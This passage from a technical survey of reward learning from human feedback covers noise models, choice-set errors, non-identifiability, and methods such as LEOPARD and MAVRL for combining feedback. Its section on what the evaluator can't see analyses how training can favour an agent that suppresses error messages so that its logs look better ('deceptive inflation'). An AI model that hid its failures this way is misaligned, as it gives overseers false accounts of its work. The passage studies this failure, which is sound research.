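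They then tested seven people. People gave demonstrations by steering a marker with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials behind these figures came from only seven people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

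A wrong β matters less when data are plentiful. Skalse and Abate prove that when a learner has a person's whole Boltzmann policy, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had five pieces of feedback and could choose only among reward functions of one fixed size, so it couldn't compensate for the error by changing the reward's scale. The fixed size also explains why a β fitted on one reward carried over to another. Outside such an experiment, a developer would have to ensure that the calibration rewards and the unknown reward are on the same scale.

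### Options the person never considered

A customer buys a packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that holds more. A learner that assumes the customer considered both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives this example and sorts such errors by how the learner's list of options differs from the person's and by whether the person had access to the best option on either list.

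They simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds containing lava and gave the learner a wrong list each time. Regret here is the true reward lost compared with a learner that had the right list, so negative regret means the wrong list happened to help.

| Error in the learner's list | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the person's options are missing | Yes | 0.04 |
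| It has extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| It has extra options, including the best | No | 0.23 |
| Both, and the extra options include the best | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the error often left the robot's plan unchanged. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that these errors cancel out on average if the person would pick the same option from either list and each pair of lists is equally likely to occur either way round. Even then, one error in each pair can do harm.

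In the last row, regret reached 24.7 in the worst case. Only this kind of error allows the person's choice to be the worst option on the learner's list. Suppose an owner with the reward Care has a remote control with two buttons. One sends the robot over the rug, and the other makes it drag the rug away, which would be worse. The owner presses the first. A learner that assumes the owner chose among the usual three routes interprets this as choosing the route that scores lowest under Care. Its posterior for Care falls from 0.33 to 0.11, and its posterior for Speed rises to 0.79.

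Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a longer list, which makes this reversal less likely. But the peanut learner's list was already too long, and so was the learner's list in their one experiment with a realistic human bias. The simulated person in that experiment considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. A better route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The learner assumed the person had considered and rejected this route, and the regret was 0.67.

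A longer list also makes the error harder to detect, because the person is less likely to do something that isn't on it. Such an action would show that the learner's model is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the learner then fall back on a safe default behaviour. Asking people which options they noticed would address the problem more directly. The main experiments used randomly drawn lists, so the averages in the table may not reflect the oversights people actually make.

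### What the evaluator can't see

Comparisons seem to avoid the problem, because the person sees both options. But a person who judges an AI agent's work may see only a log or a summary of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees an observation o and forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced it. Let Ḡ(o) be the average return of those trajectories, weighted by that belief. The evaluator then prefers o to o′ with probability

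σ(β · [Ḡ(o) − Ḡ(o′)]).

A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will treat Ḡ as the true return. Training then favours whatever looks best in the log.

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, and a failure hidden this way loses 1 more point. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. The evaluator therefore values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, and a log with a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4.

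| Policy | True expected return | Expected return as it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress any error | 3 | 4.5 |

With unlimited comparisons, training would select the third policy, although the second is better. The agent need not intend to deceive, because the evaluator's answers reward suppressing errors.

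A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. Once they think a hidden failure is more than five times as likely as an early stop, suppressing errors no longer raises the return they estimate. But suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose attempts succeed only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which has a return of 1, but the evaluator estimates its return at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging has a return of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. Training would therefore select the CUDA attempt, even though it fails nine times out of ten, because the evaluator can see its results.

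Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and this kind of training selects a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one, the selected policy must show at least one of the two failures. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

Giving the learner the correct model of the evaluator's beliefs doesn't always solve the problem. In the first case it didn't help, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have suppressed an error. The evaluator's answers therefore determine only the average reward of the two kinds of success, and the learner can assign an arbitrarily high reward to a success with suppression switched on and still fit every answer. In the second case the learner found the best policy, but Lang and colleagues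 attribute this to luck, since the data left a similar ambiguity. In another example the answers determined the returns up to a constant, and giving the learner the correct model worked. Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no such ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

The evaluators were simulated and followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, so real ones would add errors of their own. Where the answers don't settle what evaluators prefer, the developer has to show them more information. Showing full records for only some comparisons, and logs for the rest, takes less work.

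### Biases that look like preferences

People's mistakes are often biased in one direction. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, and people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes or of bad ones. Fitting β partly made up for the first two biases. When a simulated person had both, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the learner was given the exact biases. Random behaviour scores 1 on this scale. Fitting β made little difference for optimism and pessimism.

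The wet floor from the earlier example shows why optimism is harder. Suppose a person gains 4 by crossing upright and loses 10 by falling. Half of all crossings end in a fall, but the person believes that only a tenth do. They think a crossing is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 on average, but it is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3. A learner that uses the true odds infers from repeated crossings that the person doesn't much mind falling. No value of β fixes this, because β describes how often people depart from the best action, not in which direction.

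Could a learner work out the bias and the reward together, just by watching? Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that it can't. They split behaviour into a reward function r and a planner p, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π = p(r). If the owner sends the robot on the detour every day, at least three pairs explain this perfectly:

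- The owner wants the detour, and the planner always picks the best route.
- The owner wants anything but the detour, and the planner always picks the worst route.
- The owner wants nothing in particular, and the planner picks the detour regardless of the reward.

More days of watching don't help, because the three pairs make the same prediction for every day.

Preferring the simplest explanation probably won't pick out the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that explains the policy contains enough information to compute it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs above need little beyond the policy. For example, a short program can turn any policy into a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else, and "pick the best" is a short planner.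 These useless explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be, while the true account of a person's wants and biases is probably longer. Skalse and Abate note that a learner that looks for the simplest overall combination will always have such degenerate solutions available.

### Adding what behaviour leaves out

The proof applies to a learner that has only observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. People can work out each other's wants and weaknesses, presumably because they start with more than those two things.

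One response is to make a modest assumption about the planner. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that uses the Boltzmann rule and assumes that the person weighs each action as if they would act perfectly afterwards. If the learner knows the whole policy, it will correctly identify the best policies as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often, whatever the pattern of their other mistakes. This condition excludes the owner who always picks the worst route, the owner whose choices don't depend on the reward, and the optimist on the wet floor, whose most frequent action is the wrong one. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error of this kind.

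The assumption guarantees only that the inferred reward identifies the best policy correctly. For the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly, the person has to follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, though the assumed value of β can be wrong.

A second response is to collect behaviour for which someone already knows the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does this without modelling the planner. One neural network turns a set of trajectories into a summary of the task. Another predicts a state's reward from the state and this summary. Training minimises the squared error on states with known rewards, which the trajectories need not have visited.

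The team tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. The only evidence of the goal was a set of gestures in which the arm reached towards it without picking anything up. They scored each policy by the fraction of the initial distance to the goal that it removed. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the gestures scored zero or less, because the gestures never completed the task. In a simpler grid world, the method came close to the best possible score for all twelve kinds of flawed demonstrator.

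The method needs a lot of data, however. The training set for the gestures covered 1,280 tasks, each with 100 trajectories and 10,000 labelled states. In another test, the arm's movements circled a point away from the goal. With the full training set, the method scored 0.78 on picking and placing, but with 80 tasks and 100 labels per task it scored 0.02. On a simpler reaching task, the same reduction in data lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.50.

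Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the method does as well as the behaviour allows. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, that the labelled states cover every situation, and that new behaviour comes from the same source as the training behaviour. All the behaviour in these experiments came from programs. To meet the last condition with people, a researcher would have to assign them a reward, as Ghosal and colleagues did, and then assume that they pursue their own wants with the same biases. Their behaviour alone can't confirm that assumption, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

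In *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan find that an irrational person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one, provided the learner models the irrationality correctly. The two owners in the earlier example differ only in how bad they think it is to cross the rug (−1 for one, −100 for the other). If the robot never slips on the detour, two rational owners would both choose it, so a learner couldn't tell them apart. If both were pessimists who believed that the robot slips onto the rug 10% of the time, the first would still choose the detour, but the second would keep the robot still. A learner that knows about the pessimism finds out how much each owner cares about the rug, while one that doesn't will conclude that the second owner just likes the robot to stay still.

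### When a small error becomes a large one

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. Skalse and Abate measure this with the same distance between reward functions that they used for new environments, which runs from 0 to 1. They prove that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be within less than 0.5 of the true one, and at that distance the two have almost nothing in common. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about how the environment responds to actions. Both results cover optimal, Boltzmann and entropy-regularised policies.

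This can happen with the robot that could go to a desk directly, for a reward of 3, or by way of a shelf, for 1 and then 6. With a discount factor of 0.5, the longer route is worth 4, so a person with this reward prefers it by 1. If the learner thinks the factor is 0.51, it could infer rewards of −98 and 200 for the two steps, because −98 + 0.51 × 200 is also 4. With the true factor, these rewards make the longer route worth only 2, so the robot should go directly.

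A limit on the size of the rewards removes much of the danger, as it does when moving a reward to a new environment. If the learner knows that no reward exceeds 10 in size, the same error in the discount factor changes the gap between the routes by at most 0.1, and the robot still takes the right one. The theorems still give reason for caution, because developers often choose a discount factor for convenience and psychologists have found that people don't discount the future at a constant rate.

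Skalse and Abate also prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a very large error in the reward, because people who care very little behave almost alike. With β = 1, someone who prefers the detour to staying still by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. An observer would need roughly 160,000 choices to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, and a robot that guessed wrong would pursue the opposite goal. The proof relies on rewards close to zero, so a learner can avoid this case by considering only rewards above some minimum size. It could also treat near-even choices as a sign that the person doesn't mind either way.

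### Can one number represent what people value?

All of this assumes that there is a true reward function to find, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. They also argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of the values behind them, and that a rational agent needn't maximise expected utility.

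In a standard philosophical example of incommensurability, someone choosing between becoming a musician and becoming a nurse prefers neither, and still prefers neither when the musician's job pays an extra $500 a year. If the two careers had equal rewards, the raise should make the person prefer music. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule would infer equal rewards from an even split in choices, and would predict that any improvement to one career makes the person favor it.

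Suppose two owners send a robot around a rug, one to keep the rug clean and the other because it belongs to a neighbour who hasn't given permission to cross it. Their choices look identical until the neighbour agrees. A reward function can capture the difference if the reward depends on whether the neighbour has agreed. But someone has to know that permission matters before they can include it, and they can't learn that from a list of choices.

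Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. This changes what developers aim for, but a robot in front of a rug still has to choose a route, and the usual training algorithms still need a number to maximise. In a narrow task, such as driving a delivery van, people already trade time against damage, and a single number can describe those trades well enough to predict many of their choices.

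A posterior over several reward functions can also represent some of what a single one leaves out, if the robot treats one option as better only when every plausible reward function agrees. This is imperfect because the posterior normally narrows as data arrive, while someone who can't rank two careers may never be able to. A scalar reward is therefore a better approximation for everyday trade-offs than for choices like this. A learner can test for this inability to rank by noticeably improving one option and checking whether the person's choices change.

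### Checking the fit

The most common check is to hold back some of the person's choices and see how well the learner predicts them. Knox and colleagues used this check to show that regret describes people's comparisons better than total reward does. But if the held-back choices come from the same situations as the rest, they will share many of the same errors. Holding back a whole kind of situation is more informative, for example by fitting the model to choices among three routes and testing it on choices between two. This test is more likely to reveal errors in β or in the list of options. Even so, it can't distinguish between Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations, which predict the same behaviour everywhere.

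A developer should also check whether any candidate reward explains the data well. The posterior doesn't show this, because its probabilities add up to 1 however bad the candidates are. Suppose the owner in the rug example sends the robot over the rug on 45 days out of 100, keeps it still on 45, and chooses the detour on 10. With β = 1, the posterior is split evenly between Speed and Quiet, and Care is practically ruled out. Yet the average cross-entropy loss is 1.41 for both Speed and Quiet, which is worse than the 1.10 from guessing at random. Neither reward explains the owner's choices well, perhaps because two people are sharing the controls.

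Ghosal and colleagues found the same sign in their simulations. When the simulated person was extremely optimistic or pessimistic, no reward function produced a Boltzmann policy close to the person's behaviour. But when the person was extremely short-sighted, nearly every reward function fitted well, so a close fit didn't identify the true one. The developer therefore needs to check that the best candidates fit well and that the others fit clearly worse.

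The remaining check is to train a policy on the inferred reward in a changed environment and let the person judge what it does. The change can separate reward functions that led to the same behaviour before, as drying the wet floor did. Training can also expose errors that no prediction test would catch, because a policy that maximises a reward will find states that nobody demonstrated. Schwarzer and colleagues saw this when their labelled states didn't cover everywhere the robot arm could go. Some of the inferred rewards had false peaks in the gaps, and the trained policies could exploit those peaks. They suggest collecting new labels in the states the policy visits and refitting the reward.

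## Combining several kinds of feedback in one estimate

The owner in the rug example has now compared two routes, written a reward, given an instruction and settled into a habit. Each led to a separate posterior, but all four came from the same person with the same preferences, so a learner can use them together.

### Multiplying the likelihoods

Jeon and colleagues combine feedback by multiplying the likelihoods:

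P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) · P(c₂ | r) · … · P(cₙ | r).

Each factor is a Boltzmann rule with its own choice set, grounding and rationality coefficient. The table shows the four likelihoods from the rug example. The habit counts as one choice, no matter how many days it lasted.

| What the owner did | Care | Quiet | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the detour over the rug route | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
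| Wrote Speed for a room without a rug | 0.468 | 0.107 | 0.468 |
| Said "Keep off the rug" | 0.547 | 0.348 | 0.164 |
| Settled into the detour as a habit | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Product | 0.150 | 0.0066 | 0.0051 |
| Posterior, from equal priors | 0.928 | 0.041 | 0.031 |

No single piece of evidence raises the probability of Care above 0.58, but together they raise it to 0.93 because they count against different alternatives. The stated reward makes Care 4.4 times as likely as Quiet but doesn't distinguish Care from Speed. The comparison and the instruction each favour Care over Speed by a factor of about 3.3.

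The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, meaning that someone who already knew the reward would learn nothing about one answer from another. The answers can still be related, since an owner who cares about the rug will tend both to pick the detour and to say "Keep off".

Suppose instead that the owner makes one decision, to keep the robot off the rug, and expresses it twice, first by picking the detour and then by saying "Keep off the rug". An owner who wants speed picks the detour by mistake 27% of the time. If the sentence always follows the pick, the chance of getting both is also 27%, but multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.269 × 0.164, or about 4%. Counting the decision once gives probabilities of 0.846 for Care, 0.095 for Speed and 0.059 for Quiet. Multiplying therefore makes Speed look a third as likely as it is.

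A person's mistaken belief can bias several kinds of feedback in the same direction. Someone who underestimates the risk of a wet floor will cross it, recommend crossing it and give crossings high ratings. A learner that multiplies the likelihoods of these three responses treats them as independent evidence, so it counts the same error three times and becomes too confident in its estimate of the person's preferences.

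### Shrinking the feasible set

Jeon and colleagues combined three kinds of feedback on a robot arm: a proxy reward, a physical improvement and comparisons. In an improvement, the person changes the robot's trajectory to a better one, so it works like a comparison between the new trajectory and the old. They used the simplified model for people who make almost no mistakes, in which each piece of feedback becomes a set of inequalities. The feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities, so new feedback can only shrink it or leave it unchanged.

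In the two-weight version of the rug example, let w₁ be the weight on speed and w₂ the weight on crossing the rug. Only the direction of the weights matters here, because noiseless choices don't reveal their scale. Choosing the detour over the rug route requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0, which leaves half of all directions. Writing Speed as the reward for the room without a rug implies that going straight across is at least as good as staying still there, so w₁ ≥ 0, which leaves a different half. Only an eighth of all directions satisfy both conditions.

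If the robot then sets off over the rug and the owner pushes it onto the detour, this improvement gives the inequality w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0 again. Repeating an inequality doesn't change the feasible set, so feedback expressed as inequalities can't be double counted.

### Five designs

A builder who wants to use several kinds of feedback can choose among at least five designs.

| Design | What it needs | Main weakness |
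|---|---|---|
| Stages, usually demonstrations and then comparisons | A standard method for each stage | Later training can overwrite what the first stage learned |
| Conversion of everything to comparisons | A rule for turning each kind of feedback into pairs | One piece of evidence can become many |
| An average of separate reward models | A trained model for each kind of feedback | The models' scales differ, and each guesses where it has no data |
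| A sum of training losses | A weight for each loss | The weights are hard to justify |
| One joint posterior | A likelihood and a noise level for each kind of feedback | A wrong noise level gives one source too much influence |

Methods usually learn from demonstrations and comparisons in separate stages, partly because a robot can collect demonstrations passively but has to ask for comparisons (*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, 2022). *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* describes two drawbacks of this approach. Training on comparisons can erase something that only the demonstrations showed, and it's unclear where to add other evidence, such as examples of failure. The first stage usually passes on one trained network, which the second stage then changes. Passing on a whole posterior instead would avoid both problems,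 because likelihoods can be multiplied in any order.

Converting other kinds of feedback into pairwise comparisons lets a builder reuse the tools for comparisons. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) does this for people who interrupt a robot and correct it. It treats the corrected behaviour as preferred to the behaviour it replaced. It also uses the timing of the interruption to form more pairs from what the robot did just before it.

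The new pairs are not independent, so treating them as independent can overstate the evidence. Suppose the owner chooses the detour from a list that also includes staying still and ten nearly identical ways across the rug. If the learner models this as one Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the evidence favours Care over Speed by about 10 to 1. If the learner splits the choice into separate comparisons, the ratio rises to about 140,000 to 1, although the owner chose only once.

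Adding losses is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods when every loss is a negative log-likelihood and every weight is 1. A weight of 4 counts the evidence four times. In the rug example, it would increase the habit's support for Care over Speed from 2.7:1 to about 55:1, as if the owner had made four separate decisions. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a learner with one demonstration and 25 comparisons, for which there is no obvious way to set the weights by hand.

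Averaging separate reward models is difficult because their scales can differ. A model fitted to ratings may output numbers from 1 to 10, while a model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero and often no known scale. These differences wouldn't matter if every model matched the true reward up to a positive scale and potential shaping, because the average would then match it too. But when the models disagree, the one with the largest numbers dominates the average. Rescaling the outputs gives each model similar influence, even a model whose outputs are unreliable because it has no data about the situation.

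### Six simulated kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested the averaging design on ten tasks: six simulated walking and swimming robots, one robot arm and three driving scenarios. The researchers first trained expert policies on the true rewards. They then used the true rewards and the experts to generate up to 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback:

- Ratings scored a clip of up to 50 steps from 1 to 10.
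- Comparisons picked the better of two clips and left out pairs that were nearly equal.
- Demonstrations showed what an expert policy would do.
- Corrections paired a clip with an expert's better attempt from the same starting point.
- Descriptions gave the average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions.
- Descriptive preferences compared two such clusters.

The team fitted a reward model to each kind of feedback and trained policies on each model. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best policies, although demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. This ranking probably overstates how useful descriptions are, because the simulated person could state the average true reward of thousands of small clusters, and a real person who could do that would have little need for reward learning.

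The researchers then added noise to the feedback. Descriptions were the most robust, while the reward models fitted to ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise mostly flips the order of close pairs, so the model relies more on clear differences. Noise levels are hard to compare across the six kinds of feedback. For demonstrations, the researchers altered the recorded states and actions, but a clumsy person would not produce a bad demonstration that way.

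A reward model's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well a policy trained on that model would perform. On the humanoid robot, a model fitted to demonstrations had a low correlation, but the policy trained on it was almost as good as the expert. On the four-legged robot, models with high correlations produced poor policies.

Averaging all six models matched the best single kind of feedback on a running robot, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. The team also tried giving less weight to uncertain models, which helps only if their uncertainty tracks their errors. In a preliminary experiment on the running robot, every pair of feedback kinds without corrections did better than either kind alone, while combinations that included corrections often did poorly. Which kinds of feedback are included may therefore matter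 as much as how they are averaged.

### Preferences with good and bad demonstrations

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* introduces a method called LEOPARD, which keeps each demonstration as a single choice instead of splitting it into pairs. It turns all the feedback into rankings. Good demonstrations rank above anything the agent has done, and bad demonstrations rank below it. If the teacher has also ranked the demonstrations, those rankings are added. For each trajectory τ in a ranking, the likelihood includes the factor

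exp(β · r(τ)) / [exp(β · r(τ)) + Σ exp(β · r(τ′))],

where the sum runs over every τ′ ranked below τ. This is the Boltzmann probability of choosing τ from a set containing itself and everything below it. With only two trajectories, it is the Bradley-Terry model. The learner needs only trajectories that it has already seen, which avoids a sum over every possible trajectory.

If the total loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the reward function agrees with every ranking, because each pair it puts in the wrong order adds at least that much. Agreement is not always desirable, because the method still assumes that the demonstrations are better even if the agent becomes better than the demonstrator. The opposite problem arose in Cliff Walking, a grid world with a steep drop, where the agent's early attempts could be as bad as the bad demonstrations. The researchers therefore removed the assumption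 that bad demonstrations rank below the agent's behaviour.

The tests of LEOPARD used four simulated tasks, with 16 runs per setting. A program generated the comparisons from the true reward, and agents trained on the true reward (or on its opposite) supplied the demonstrations. LEOPARD beat both rival methods on every task when it had good demonstrations and comparisons. On the running-robot task, it scored 5,650, while the best version of the rival that learned in stages scored 1,540. Some of this advantage may have come from the rankings of the demonstrations, which the rivals couldn't use.

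A second experiment varied the mixture while scaling down the amount of each kind, so that a mixture didn't simply mean more feedback.

| Feedback | Running robot | Cliff Walking | Lunar lander | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
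| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Good demonstrations alone did best on two of the four tasks. Adding comparisons gave the highest score on the running robot, but the gain was about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. Bad demonstrations helped in Cliff Walking, where a single step over the edge is heavily penalized, but hurt on the walking and running robots. The method's large advantage over its rivals is therefore better evidence for the way it uses feedback than for the value of mixing several kinds.

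### MAVRL: one posterior for four kinds of feedback

Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, builds the joint posterior directly, with a separate likelihood for each kind of feedback. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. For demonstrations, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps.

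Ratings need cutpoints, which are the thresholds between one grade and the next. If F is the logistic function and ψₖ is the upper cutpoint of grade k, then

P(grade k | r) = F(ψₖ − r(ξ)) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − r(ξ)).

Suppose the owner grades the detour as bad, fair or good, with cutpoints at 0 and 1. Under Care or Speed the detour has a reward of 1, so the chance of "good" is 1 − F(0), or 50%. Under Quiet its reward is 0 and the chance falls to 27%. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from bad to fair can differ in size from the step from fair to good. If the learner also has to estimate the cutpoints, it can add the same constant to them and to every reward without changing any prediction.

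The model of stops assumes that people lose patience as mistakes accumulate. Let Δₜ be the worth of the best action at step t minus the worth of the action the robot took. If the person has not yet stopped the robot, the chance that they do so at step τ is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δₜ),

where the sum runs over the steps up to τ. A larger λ means a stricter person, and a ρ below 1 means that old mistakes fade. With λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, suppose the robot makes no mistake at the first step and loses 1 point at each of the next two. The chances of a stop are 0 at the first step, 18% at the second and 26% at the third. The person lets all three steps pass 61% of the time, so not pressing the button is also evidence, though weaker.

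This differs from Jeon and colleagues' model of the off switch, in which a press means that stopping is better than the robot's plan. Under MAVRL's model, a person might stop a robot whose plan was better than standing still but much worse than what it could have done. The same press can support different conclusions about the reward under the two models.

### The single objective

MAVRL doesn't compute the joint posterior exactly but trains an approximation, q. One neural network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward. A second network estimates Q, which the demonstrations and stops require. Each training step works as follows:

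1. Take a batch of each kind of feedback.
2. Draw random rewards from the means and variances for the states and actions in the batch.
3. Calculate the log-likelihood of the feedback under those rewards and add up the results for all four kinds.
4. Subtract a penalty for moving away from the prior, and add a term that rewards agreement between the two networks.
5. Adjust both networks to increase the total.

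In symbols, training maximises

Σ E[ln P(feedback of kind m | r, Q)] − λ₁ · KL(q ‖ prior) + λ₂ · (agreement),

where the sum runs over the kinds of feedback m, and the average is over rewards drawn from q. The agreement term favours rewards close to Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, a′), because an action's worth should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the next action.

The builder has to supply the noise levels, such as β for comparisons and λ for stops, and these, rather than separate weights, determine how much each answer counts. Noise levels are easier to defend than arbitrary weights because the builder can measure them by fitting β to each kind of feedback separately. The builder also has to tune λ₁ and λ₂. Finally, q treats the rewards of different states as independent, although a comparison of two clips constrains only the difference between their total rewards.

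### What the combination gained

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three grid worlds and three simple control tasks. They scored policies by their true return, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 100. In the grids, the learner inferred different things from each of the four kinds of feedback. Demonstrations made it confident along the expert's path but left it uncertain about most of the grid. Comparisons informed it about more of the grid but sometimes led it to assign high rewards to places the robot merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops identified places to avoid.

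With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL scored 100 on two grids and 95 on the third, while averaging separately trained reward models scored between 47 and 94. On a spacecraft-landing task, MAVRL scored 93.5 and averaging scored 60. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior, did about as well as MAVRL or worse on the grids and took about 155 seconds per run, compared with under 5 for MAVRL. It also has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, which made it impractical for the control tasks.

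A good policy did not require an accurate reward. The team measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, ignoring differences in scale, constants and potential shaping. A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent, and an unrelated reward would score about 0.71. On the grid with a cliff, combining all four kinds of feedback led to a perfect policy and the smallest distance of any combination, but that distance was still 0.48.

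Much of the gain could come from having more data. On the grids, the full combination used 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, while the compar
isons-only learner used just the 64 comparisons. The team therefore ran a second test that gave every combination the same total, 64 pieces of feedback on the grids and 256 on the landing task. They used an automatic search to choose how to divide the total among the kinds of feedback.

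| Task | Best single kind, usual amounts | All four, usual amounts | Best single kind, equal total | Best pair, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Landing | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 101.4 | 112.4 |

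On the other two control tasks, nearly every combination scored close to 100. With the same total amount of feedback, comparisons alone beat all four kinds combined on two grids. The gap is far larger than the uncertainty in the scores on the grid with traps, but not on the grid with sparse rewards. Demonstrations alone did best on the landing task under either budget. Demonstrations and ratings were the strongest pair on three of the four tasks in the table. On the grid with a cliff, they scored 99 together, while no single kind scored above 62.

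In theory, combining two sources is always better than using either alone if each rules out something the other allows, but that result assumes unlimited data from both. With a fixed budget, every stop takes the place of a comparison or a rating. The search could have used almost the whole budget on comparisons, which should have brought the score for all four kinds together close to the score for comparisons alone. The combined score fell short of that, so some of the shortfall may come from the search rather than the mixture.

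The test is also a limited guide to practice. It counts a demonstration and a rating as one piece of feedback each, though a demonstration usually takes a person much longer. The search scored each division of the budget by the true return, which a developer with real users wouldn't know.

### When one source is bad

To test robustness, Baur and colleagues corrupted one kind of feedback at a time without changing the learner's assumptions about it. The table shows the share of normal performance that remained when the learner had all four kinds.

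| Corrupted feedback | Cliff | Sparse rewards | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Ratings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Stops | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Demonstrations | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| All four | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The other sources made up for corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops. A learner that had only the corrupted comparisons kept 25% to 79% of its normal performance. But on the first two grids, corrupting the demonstrations alone did about as much damage as corrupting all the feedback, even though each grid had only one demonstration and 384 other pieces of feedback.

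The assumed noise level probably explains this. The corrupted demonstrator acted almost at random, with β = 0.1, but the learner assumed β = 10. Under that assumption, a demonstrator is about 22,000 times as likely to choose an action worth 1 point more than another, so the learner treated every random step as strong evidence. A joint posterior weighs each source by the reliability its builder assumed, even if that assumption is wrong. Baur and colleagues note that the learner could estimate the noise levels along with the reward, which might let it detect that the demonstration conflicts with the other feedback.

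### How much of this involved real people?

Programs generated all the feedback in the experiments on averaging, LEOPARD and MAVRL. This let the researchers measure success exactly, but the experiments couldn't test the independence condition because the programs derived each piece of feedback from the true reward and added separate random errors. No simulated person misunderstood the task and so gave a bad demonstration, a bad rating and a bad comparison.

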